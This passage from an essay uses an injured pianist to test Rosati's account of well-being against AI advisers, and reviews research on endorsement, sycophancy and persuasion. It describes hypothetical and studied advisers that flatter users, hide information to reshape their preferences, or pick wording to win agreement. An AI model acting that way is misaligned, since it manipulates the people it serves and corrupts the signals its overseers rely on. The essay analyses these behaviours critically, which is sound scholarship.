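But the imagined choice cannot be wrong, because it gives the chosen self her authority. A supporter can reply that this is safe because every candidate is already informed and consistent, so none of them would drink the petrol. However, Ines would choose among them with her present attitudes, including any prejudice against teachers that she has never examined. She would also have to be aware of all her ideal selves at once, which seems to require much of the knowledge that Sobel and Rosati thought no single viewpoint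 could hold. If she knew them only from short descriptions, her choice might depend on who wrote the descriptions.

### Doubting that any idealization settles the matter

A more sceptical view holds that every idealization needs a decision by the actual person before it has any authority over her. If we try to avoid this by choosing the idealization that Ines already favours, we make her opinion about idealizations immune to criticism, even though she may be as confused about them as about anything else. She may also favour different idealizations on different days.

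To choose the idealization that Ines would favour after idealization, we would first have to know which idealization to use. Many idealizations would lead her to favour whichever one she had undergone. If someone brainwashed Ines into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful to him, because she would believe he had shown her how much paperclips matter.

A longer process does not solve the problem. Ten copies of Ines could think for a thousand years and check one another's reasoning, but a hundred copies could think for longer and might reject the ten's conclusions. If the ideal process must be one that no better process could correct, it is unclear where to stop.

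An adviser with complete information might also become too strange to trust. Suppose a vastly more intelligent version of Ines says that the best future contains no music and nothing else the actual Ines has a word for, and that preferring a concert to this future would be a terrible mistake. The actual Ines would agree if she went through the process that produced this adviser. But she can't tell from this whether the process would give her a better understanding or just replace her values.

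On the sceptical view, Ines should treat these possible selves as a group of advisers. She should consider what each of them would want, but she has to decide how much weight to give it. She may still be wrong about her injury, how to get what she wants or what an adviser would say. And if every improved version of Ines that she takes seriously opposes ruining her hand for one more season, she has good grounds for calling it a mistake, even if they disagree about teaching.

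Where they disagree, her decision partly creates the standard by which others could judge it, so there is no correct answer for her to get wrong. This does not fit the experience of making such a decision very well. If Ines wonders whether to trust her strange adviser, she seems to be trying to find something out, and hearing that the answer depends on her choice would not reassure her much. A sceptic can reply that wanting an answer does not show that one already exists.

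### How a person can be wrong about whom to trust

Hawkins allows more straightforwardly for people to be wrong, because she does not require a person's potential good to motivate them in advance. Martha might trust her present temperament, refuse the medication and miss a better life. Her trust would then be a mistake, even if no calm reflection could have revealed it. But when Martha decides, there may be nothing in her that connects her with that better life, and Rosati introduced the second tier to supply this connection.

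The other views can also accept that people are sometimes wrong to trust or distrust a judgment, because their reasons may include false beliefs. Maud dismisses what she would want after experiencing more pleasure because she thinks that pleasure comes from the devil and corrupts a person's judgment. If that belief is false, her distrust resembles the desire of the man who wants to drink from the bottle because he thinks it holds gin. She presumably wants her trust to depend on what really corrupts people, so her distrust is mistaken by a standard she already accepts. This explanation does not need conditions that everyone respects or an adviser who has lived every life.

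Showing Maud that she is wrong is much harder. Her belief is religious, and no evidence available to her is likely to settle it. An adviser could tell her that her distrust depends on the belief without being able to prove the belief false.

Martha's distrust may not depend on a false belief. She can accept every prediction about the medicated woman's life and still feel that the woman is a stranger whose wishes have no claim on her. If she still feels this way after correcting all her factual errors, the sceptical view implies that she makes no mistake in refusing to defer to that woman. On Hawkins's view, however, Martha may still be refusing the best life open to her.

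## Turning the requirement into a test of AI advice

An AI adviser cannot observe what Ines would care about if she were rested and thinking well, but it can explain its verdict and record her reply. Designers who want advice to connect with the actual person therefore tend to look for the user's endorsement. That word can refer to several different facts about the user.

### Four things that "she endorses it" can mean

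Suppose the adviser has told Ines that her informed self wants her to stop performing and teach. "Ines endorses this" could then mean any of the following:

- **Ratification.** She says yes after the adviser has explained its verdict.
- **Considered agreement.** She would say yes under ordinary optimal conditions.
- **Caring about the outcome.** She would care about teaching itself.
- **Caring about the verdict.** Under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care that her informed self wants her to teach.

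Of these descriptions, only caring about the verdict is Rosati's second tier. Ines ratifies a verdict at a particular moment, whereas the other descriptions may be true of her even if nobody ever asks her.

A person can ratify advice without meeting the second tier. Suppose it is eleven at night, Ines has a concert in two days, and the adviser has spent an hour answering her objections. She types "Fine, you're right", mostly to end the conversation. The next morning, calm and rested, she does not care what a better-informed Ines would want.

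Sleep would not change the answer of an Ines who agrees out of deference. She has followed the adviser on tax, diet and travel for two years, and its advice has always been sound. She would agree to teach under ordinary optimal conditions too, but only because of the adviser's record. If it had recommended the same post because most retired pianists like teaching, she would have agreed just as readily. This is considered agreement without the second tier, since what she would want for herself plays no part in it. (If she trusts the adviser because she thinks it knows what she would want, her deference does express concern for her informed self.)

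The second tier can also be met when Ines refuses. She may not intend to cancel her spring concerts and still be troubled that she would choose teaching for herself if she knew what was coming. She respects the source of the verdict but cannot yet want the outcome. A system that counted only a "yes" would wrongly classify teaching as failing Rosati's requirement.

If Ines has always longed to teach, she may care about the outcome but not about her fully informed self's verdict. Her longing does not satisfy the second tier, so teaching could meet the requirement only through some other standpoint that she respects.

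"Do you agree?" is therefore the wrong question for testing the second tier. A better one would be: "Suppose I am right about what you would want for yourself. Does that matter to you, even if you still don't want to teach?" Ines can answer yes without agreeing to do anything. Her answer is only a self-report, and experiments on agreement are evidence about how far a designer can trust it.

### Approval from the user's final preferences

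*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) offers a formal version of endorsement. It starts from evidence that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems. A system that aims only to satisfy preferences can therefore succeed by changing them.

Their model follows a user and a system through a series of time steps, from 0 to T. At each step t there is a state of the world, a state of the user's beliefs and a state of her preferences, θ_t. Her preferences have layers, which run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. What the system does, and how it presents information and options, affects the world, her beliefs and her preferences at the next step. The whole course of events is a trajectory, τ. The system tries to improve the user's well-being, as well as it can estimate it, but may use only policies that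 satisfy certain constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

Here θ_T stands for the user's preferences at the final step. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she would be with the course of events if she judged it by those preferences. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision and low if she stably approves of what happened. J_refl is the resulting cost of the trajectory, and ε_refl is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer tolerates.

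Suppose Ines takes a teaching post on the adviser's recommendation, and T is five years later. If she looks back and wishes she had played one last season first, which she could easily have done, D_refl is high. The choice of T can decide the result. If Ines dislikes the first two years and enjoys teaching from the fifth, the recommendation may fail at two years and pass at five. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the constraint depends on T. As alternatives, they mention requiring endorsement throughout a period or adding up regret with a discount. They leave open how to measure D_refl.

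The more serious difficulty is that θ_T is part of the trajectory, so the system helps produce the preferences the user judges it by. It can lower D_refl either by finding a course that suits her or by changing her until she approves of the course she is on.

Some invented figures show the effect. One adviser sets out both options fairly. Ines chooses teaching and has some regrets after five years, so D_refl is 0.2. Another adviser hides concert news from her, praises her lessons extravagantly and steers her away from her old colleagues until she no longer misses the stage, so D_refl is only 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the constraint rules out the fair adviser and allows the manipulative one.

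Kanwal and Tran add two other constraints. Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a user's preferences not grow. Bounded influence limits the distance between the preferences she would be expected to have under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. There is a limit on this distance at every step and another on the sum of the distances. The manipulative adviser would probably break both constraints, because it misleads Ines about her lessons and changes her preferences a great deal.

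Bounded influence works less well in subtler cases because it measures how far preferences move, regardless of the cause. If Ines would never have taught under the baseline policy, any fondness she develops for her pupils by teaching them counts toward the limit, just as it would if flattery had produced it. A strict limit could therefore exclude a recommendation because it would turn out well, while a loose one would allow a small push that tips a close decision.

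The formula also averages before it compares. Suppose the adviser's methods are equally likely to make Ines devoted to teaching or disgusted by it. If numbers represent her preferences, the two changes can cancel out, leaving an average that shows no influence. A designer could avoid this by measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging the distances.

The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a pushy human careers adviser, an AI adviser that pushed Ines just as hard would show no divergence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention helps limit manipulation but is inadequate where a person's existing path reflects addiction or discrimination.

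Rosati's second tier gives a designer another way to deal with shaped preferences. The designer can treat θ_T as a candidate for Rosati's conditions C and ask whether Ines, thinking clearly now, cares what she would approve of after five years with each adviser. She may well care about a judgment she formed by working in a classroom, but she would surely dismiss one produced by flattery and a lack of news about concerts, much as she would dismiss what she would want under hypnosis.

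To answer, Ines has to know how she would later come to approve. So the designer could keep the reflective endorsement constraint and add a disclosure rule. The adviser would tell Ines that she will probably approve in five years, explain what will have led her to approve, and then ask whether approval reached that way matters to her.

### Values that a conversation helps to form

A user's preferences may change within a single conversation. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that after a long dialogue it becomes hard to tell the preferences a user would have reported unprompted from the model's suggestions that she simply accepted. Her satisfaction may mean that the system has understood her or that it has subtly manipulated her, which is a direct objection to using ratification as the test.

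Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured representations meant to distinguish a person's values from her cravings, passing fashions and reactions to social pressure. One application is an assistant that identifies lasting values that users "would endorse upon reflection". If a user mentions healthy living, for example, the assistant would ask what matters to her about it. It might learn that she wants energy and enjoyment of exercise more than good laboratory results.

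In this proposal the user endorses a value, but may not endorse a particular recommendation based on it. After long thought, Ines might endorse passing on what she knows about the piano. An adviser could reason from this value to recommending a teaching post. She could follow every step and still not care that her informed self wants her to take it. She might prefer to write a book on fingering, which would serve the same value. So an adviser that tests whether she endorses the value has to test separately whether she endorses the recommendation.

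Edelman and colleagues also describe an existing method, moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about how a chatbot should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interview identifies what each person pays attention to when choosing an answer. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

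This result suggests that people can respect a source without having chosen its verdict, which is the kind of attitude the second tier requires. But the participants were judging the fairness of a policy for many users. Ines could consider the procedure fair and still not care what it implied about her own life.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that tries to learn one person's view by helping her form it. The user names a value, such as respectfulness, and comments on examples of a computer agent's behaviour. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. If her view changes, she goes through the examples again. Once she confirms that her view is stable, the system asks about cases it finds hard to classify. A language model then uses the whole conversation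 to judge new behaviour on her behalf.

Blair and colleagues tested the system in two studies. In the first, each agent on a small grid owned an orchard, and 21 participants judged whether an agent picking apples behaved respectfully. The system predicted their judgments with 68% balanced accuracy, against 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. (Balanced accuracy weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%.) In the second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but a simple neural network trained on 30 of each participant's own answers reached 79%.

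The interviews in the first study showed that the system's suggestions had influenced how some participants defined respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and for some participants it probably was, since they had met cases that their first definition handled badly. But participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so if a suggestion changed someone's definition, a model given that suggestion would be better at predicting their labels. Part of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from the system's influence on the views it was predicting.

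The user's confirmation that her view is stable has a similar weakness as a test of endorsement. To limit the time each person spent, Blair and colleagues let participants return to the examples at most once, and only seven of the 21 in the first study did so. Even a view that stayed the same through many rounds might not satisfy the second tier. Ines could remain indifferent to what her informed self wants, or she could keep a liking for teaching that the system had suggested to her.

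### What two AI companies ask of their models

Companies that build chatbots have started to include the user's reflection in their published rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, addresses the danger that people will rely on Claude too much. It counts reliance as acceptable if it is of a kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest.

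This standard is closest to considered agreement, because it concerns what the user would say after thinking. It applies to ways of using Claude, not to Claude's verdicts about how to live. Suppose Ines talks to the adviser every night before she practises. Under Anthropic's standard, this habit is acceptable if she would approve of it on reflection. Anthropic doesn't say in this passage what kind of reflection is needed. If Ines reflects only in conversation with the adviser, her approval may result from the reliance she is supposed to be assessing.

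Anthropic does not let a prediction of what a user would decide on reflection override what she actually decides. It wants Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If she asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it her way. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

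OpenAI takes up the same problem in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and organized it around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

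*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Model Spec's passage on reflection. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a user about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection. GPT can point this out and help her think. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has already made, because a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism.

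In another of OpenAI's examples, someone is comparing job offers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Under this rule, an adviser that favoured teaching because Ines once complained about touring would have to tell her so. She could then correct it by explaining that her complaint was about one bad hotel.

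The example nearest to Rosati's second tier is in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, which describes a user who has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model asks whether he wants to make an exception and places the order if he says yes. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, the model should not ask.

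This user chose a standpoint himself when he told the model in advance that what he wants when calm should count against what he wants when a craving strikes. When the model checks with him, he can consider whether that earlier judgment still matters to him. If he confirms the order, he may have stopped caring about the judgment, or he may still care and simply want the fondant more. The model places the order in both cases, because under OpenAI's rule his latest explicit statement prevails. thezvi objects that users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the restriction a considerable nuisance to lift.

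The sweets rule is a sensible way to decide what the model should do, because the user can enforce his earlier wish by repeating it. But it would be a poor guide to what he cares about, since someone can care a great deal about his calm judgment and still order the fondant.

### Why a predicted yes is not a yes

OpenAI's rule against treating predictions as decisions might seem unnecessary if the predictions were good enough. An adviser with a very accurate model of Ines could predict her response to any verdict and skip the conversation.

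The debate over Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition includes a design of this kind, which answers another of Sobel's objections to idealized advisers. An adviser used to a far richer existence might see the actual person's life as many people would see their own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. The proposed remedy is to give the adviser an accurate model of the actual person's reactions. The adviser would then know that a morning without pain would delight Ines, even if it looked trivial to a being with much greater powers.

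Such a model should improve the advice. If the judge knows that Ines would be wretched during her first two years in a classroom, it has a reason to recommend that she compose instead or start gradually. In Rosati's terms, the model helps with the first tier but does not satisfy the second. Even if the judge correctly predicts that Ines will not care about its verdict, that prediction does not make her any less alienated from it.

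The judge also has to decide which predicted reactions count. An accurate model would predict that Ines would want heroin very much if she became addicted, but that is no reason to give her any. One answer is to assess her possible future desires by her present values, including her views about acquiring new desires. This comes close to the second tier, because later approval would count only if it mattered to her now, although the judge would still be estimating what matters to her.

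Suppose the estimate is certain to be right. The adviser knows that Ines, under ordinary optimal conditions, would care that her informed self wants her to teach. Rosati's second tier concerns what a person *would* care about, so a correct prediction is enough to show that it is met. The second tier therefore allows that teaching could be good for Ines even if nobody ever asked her.

The prediction does not give the adviser permission to act. A man may know for certain that his wife would agree to a mortgage, but the bank still needs her signature. By signing, she takes on an obligation, and until then she can set conditions or change her mind. If the adviser cancelled Ines's concerts because she would have agreed, it would take away her chance to agree only to a shorter season, or to decide after speaking to her family.

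In practice the estimate will be uncertain. Blair and colleagues' system was often wrong about simple judgments of respect, even after a dialogue with each participant. Asking Ines can also bring out information that no model of her contains. For example, she might notice from the explanation that the adviser wrongly assumed she still lives near the conservatoire.

Accurate prediction can also make an actual yes less informative. An adviser that can predict Ines's reply to a hundred explanations could show her the one most likely to get her to agree. Her agreement would be real, but it would largely reflect the adviser's choice of words. To prevent this, the designer should have the system choose an explanation for its accuracy and completeness, without using any prediction of whether she will say yes.

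### Facts and duties fall outside the requirement

Rosati's requirement is about what can be good for a person, so a designer has to separate this from everything else in an answer. Suppose Ines asks whether she should stop performing, and the adviser replies with four points:

- Another season will probably cost her the feeling in two fingers.
- She would be better off teaching.
- If she might withdraw from a friend's charity concert, she ought to warn the organizers now.
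- The adviser can write to the conservatoire about a post.

Only the claim that Ines would be better off teaching has to pass the two tiers. The truth of the forecast about her fingers doesn't depend on what she cares about. Her disagreement may still be evidence against the forecast, because she may know, for instance, that the surgeon examined her before a successful course of physiotherapy. The adviser should revise the forecast for a reason like that, but not because Ines finds it alien.

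OpenAI treats facts in a broadly similar way. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. In an example from the revised Model Spec, reported by Clubic, users who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. Such a request changes what the model writes without making any claim more or less true.

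The warning to the concert organizers is also outside the requirement, because Ines owes it to other people. They will have an empty stage whether or not she cares about them. On Williams's view of reasons, she has no internal reason to warn them if nothing in her motives could lead her to care. That is a separate thesis about reasons for action, and it does not imply that the organizers have no claim on her or that the adviser should leave the duty out. Similarly, Rosati's requirement gives the participants in Blair and colleagues' car study no authority over which pedestrians a car may endanger, however carefully they have reflected.

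The adviser needs Ines's actual permission for the letter to the conservatoire. Ratification has a proper use here, because she is authorizing someone to act for her. She could give permission even if she doubts that teaching would be good for her, perhaps just to find out what the post pays.

Some recommendations combine a benefit with a duty. The adviser might tell Ines that looking after her sick father would be good for her and that she owes it to him. If she does not care what her informed self would want about this, the adviser may have to withdraw the claim that she would benefit. It should not withdraw the claim about what she owes her father, or present that duty as a benefit to make it more attractive to her.

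## Finding out what a user's agreement after an explanation shows

If Ines, the injured pianist, hears the adviser's reasons why she should teach and agrees, the designer knows only that she has agreed. Rosati's second tier requires that Ines, thinking as well as she normally can, would care what her informed self wants for her. Her agreement is evidence of this only if she would have been less likely to agree if she didn't care.

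Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of users who care would say yes after an explanation, but so would 70% of those who do not. If a designer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ines cares, her yes should raise that estimate to only about 56%. To learn more, the designer needs conditions under which users who do not care would not say yes.

Someone who agrees because she is tired or deferential would probably have agreed to the opposite verdict too. Agreement is therefore better evidence of endorsement if it depends on the merits of the verdict. It is even better evidence if Ines still agrees after several weeks and after hearing an equally able case for the rival option, and if her later choices and feelings reflect that agreement. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often ordinary agreement would pass these tests.

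### Wanting to hear from an adviser and agreeing with it

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the values an adviser appeals to from the decision it recommends. They had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a 21-item questionnaire about their values. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas, with replies from three AI advisers matched in different ways to that person's values. After each dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

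One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation. The table shows paraphrased replies for someone who ranks caring for others above achievement. The percentages cover all eight dilemmas.

| Reply | What matched the participant's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Go, because being there shows that you care | Decision and reasons | 31% |
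| Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | Decision only | 29% |
| Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | Reasons only | 40% |

People can want to consult a source whose verdict goes against the option their values seem to favour. This is a reason to ask users separately whether they respect the source and whether they accept its verdict.

But when two advisers both recommended the favoured option, matching reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%), so the result does not show that people simply prefer advisers who share their values. Participants seem to have liked the combination of familiar values and an unexpected conclusion, perhaps because it gave them something to think about. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from questionnaire scores, which may not match what a participant would have decided, so some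 people may have picked the third adviser because it recommended what they wanted to do anyway.

The preference did not carry over to new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Participants could now choose one of the three advisers or none, without seeing what any would recommend, and no adviser was reliably the favourite. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks involved different situations, but the consulting and acting tasks shared the same ones, so the rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people can welcome an adviser's opinion and still refuse to let it act. All the choices were hypothetical.

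Other experiments found that people like advisers who agree with them. In both a hypothetical and a live chat study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received affirming answers rated themselves 13% more likely to use the system again for similar questions. People's stated wishes may not predict this preference. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that what people say they want from AI does not always match what they prefer when they use it.

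The two findings are compatible. The flattering systems affirmed what users had said about their own situations, whereas the advisers in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* answered prepared dilemmas, not the participants' own. Ines is asking about her own life, so flattery is the greater danger for her. If the adviser praises her judgement before asking whether she respects its source, she may answer out of gratitude.

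### Whether explanations make people agree with wrong advice

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether agreement depends on the merits of an answer. In the experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

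| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links alone raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71.4% wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 28.2% if it did. Links are only a partial remedy, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

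Results elsewhere are mixed. In a preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people's decisions became no more accurate.

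The most encouraging case involves fact-checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI system's verdict on a claim together with the relevant evidence, and could use the verdict or do more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to analyse the same experiment, found that explanations did not measurably change how much people relied on wrong verdicts. Seeing the evidence may have kept the explanations from misleading people, but this experiment differs from the others in too many other ways to be sure.

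These questions all had correct answers, but nobody can look up whether Ines should teach. Landes, Francis and Everett studied decisions more like hers in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026). In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In their third study, 663 British participants gave an opinion, read an AI system's recommendation to take the selfish option, and gave their opinion again.

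Some participants read a recommendation with sensible reasons, others read one followed only by a restatement of the dilemma, and others read one with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated. On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues concluded that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough, without being persuaded by its reasons.

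That conclusion may be too strong, because the reason for choosing the higher price is obvious and participants who read no reasons could easily have thought of it themselves. But the experiment does show that when a user agrees after a good explanation, the explanation may have had no effect.

An adviser's record also had little effect on how much it influenced people. In an earlier study with 490 participants, Landes and colleagues had the system give either useful or ridiculous advice before the dilemma. When asked about teammates who were not doing their share, for example, the ridiculous version recommended daily interpretive dance. People trusted this version less, but its later recommendation influenced them just as much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that people rated helpful AI advisers as more reliable, but that a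 helpful record did not significantly change how often the advisers persuaded them. In the last section, one version of Ines agreed because the adviser had been right for two years, but these results suggest that she might have agreed with a much worse one.

People are less likely to notice a missing step in an explanation than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 participants a picture, a described situation, and an AI system's moral verdict with its reasoning. The researchers had put errors in some of the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of cases with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of cases with a missing step. Even the 39.4% overstates how often they noticed the missing step, since 15.5% reported an error when the reasoning was intact. Missing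 steps barely reduced agreement, from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but left agreement about the same.

If the adviser failed to mention that the teaching post lasts only one year, Ines would probably agree almost as readily as if the post were permanent.

### How long the effect of a conversation lasts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much conversation can change people's opinions. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, most of them with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the later ratings with those of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

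When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger share of the immediate effect, between 36% and 42%, remained after one month. So if Ines still agrees a month after a persuasive conversation, she may still be under its influence.

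The effect on real choices also faded. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, but about four and a half months later the researchers found no effect on a new donation decision. Giving away money is more demanding than ticking a box, but the first gift did not show that people had acquired a lasting concern for the charity.

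The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed one down and limited its messages to human length, it made about 12 and persuaded no better than coached elite competitive debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

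An effect that lasts is not necessarily based on good reasons. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a short conversation shifted people's moral judgements in whichever direction the researchers had chosen, and the shift lasted at least two weeks. The experiment had only about fifty participants, and the two-week result was barely statistically significant. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat an attitude as a person's own merely because it lasted.

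### What people think later of advice they followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, came closest to testing how advice works out for people who accept it. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or, in a control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the system's advice.

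This figure is less impressive given that 59.5% of the control group, who chatted about hobbies, also reported following some advice that came up in their conversations. People also followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about small ones. So if Ines does what the adviser recommends, that is only weak evidence that she cares about the recommendation or its source.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, and found that personal advice helped no more than advice about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but by the follow-up the groups no longer differed in well-being. These are averages, so some people may have benefited a great deal and others not at all.

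There seems to be no controlled study of whether people regret AI advice they accepted, so the best evidence is observational. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines records of real conversations, describes users who let an AI system write messages to people close to them and later told it things like "it wasn't me". But most users who acted on false beliefs that a system had encouraged, for example by ending a relationship, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. A user's regret is therefore useful information for the designer, but a user who expresses none may be satisfied or may still be mistaken.

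The table sets out what the main studies measured and how each measure bears on the endorsement requirement.

| Study | Measure | Bearing on the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, on matching values | Hypothetical choice of adviser | Respect for a source, apart from its verdict |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Feelings about the adviser and intention to return | Whether approval of a source comes from flattery |
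| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Stated agreement on facts | Whether agreement depends on the merits |
| Landes and colleagues | Stated moral judgement, before and after | Whether reasons produce the agreement |
| Park and colleagues, on flawed reasoning | Noticing errors, and stated agreement | Whether the person examined the reasons |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Stated attitude and a real donation, then both again | Whether agreement lasts and affects choices |
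| Luettgau and colleagues | Reported action, feelings and later judgement | Whether accepted advice affects later life |

None of these studies measured caring in Rosati's sense. No researcher asked participants whether they cared what a better-informed version of themselves would want. Several studies included attention checks, but passing one does not show that a person is thinking as well as she normally can. A designer can learn from the results how a yes might mislead, but not how many users who say yes really care.

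### When an explanation informs and when it alters

Ordinary optimal conditions include attention to readily available information but exclude hypnosis, so a designer has to decide whether an explanation is more like information or more like hypnosis. An explanation informs Ines if it gives her accurate and relevant things to consider and she would have answered differently had the facts been different. It alters her if it would have led her to the same answer whatever the facts were.

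By this standard, links to sources informed Theta's users, because agreement rose when Theta was right and fell when it was wrong. The AI persuaders in the policy experiments did much more to alter people, since false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Conversation still differs from hypnosis, because a hypnotist's suggestions need not be plausible, while participants in the laptop study rejected absurd reasons. People seem to reject obvious nonsense but miss omissions and confident errors.

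How strongly Ines feels about an explanation is a poor guide to whether it has informed her or altered her. A recording of a real lesson might move her to tears and still inform her, if it shows what the lessons are usually like. But if the adviser had picked the best ten minutes of the year and shown her nothing comparable from the stage, the recording would alter her, because her reaction would reflect the selection even though every image was accurate.

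An AI adviser also changes which information is readily available. Before Ines had one, she could have read her surgeon's report in an afternoon, but not studied the careers of two hundred injured pianists. Now she can ask for a summary of those careers, so a reasonable reading of Rosati's conditions would include that information. But it has to reach her in a form she can attend to. If she is given thirty-seven claims in fifteen minutes, she may come away with only the impression that there are many reasons to teach.

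Ines can also test the explanation itself with the disclosure rule from the last section. She will probably stand by her answer if she learns that the surgeon's forecast changed her mind, but she may want to think again if she learns that the system chose its wording because that wording had produced the most agreement among similar users. The test works only if the designer is honest and knows what changed her mind.

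A designer can test the system on volunteers before Ines uses it, since nobody can observe what she would have said if the facts had been different. Some volunteers would receive an explanation of a correct forecast and others an equally fluent explanation of an incorrect one. If agreement rises by the same amount in both groups, the explanations are not helping people to judge. For a verdict without a known answer, such as whether to teach, the designer can give one group the case for teaching and a similar group the case against, using the same facts. If each group agrees with the case it was given, the explanation is producing the agreement.

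### A protocol for testing a yes

The protocol below is for important decisions that are hard to reverse. Using it for every purchase would exhaust the user and make their answers worse. Each step draws on the experiments above, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

At every stage, the designer asks Ines how much she wants to teach. The designer also asks how much it matters to her what she would want for herself if she knew how her injury would develop and what each life open to her would be like. Ines answers each question on a scale from 0 to 10 or says "I don't know".

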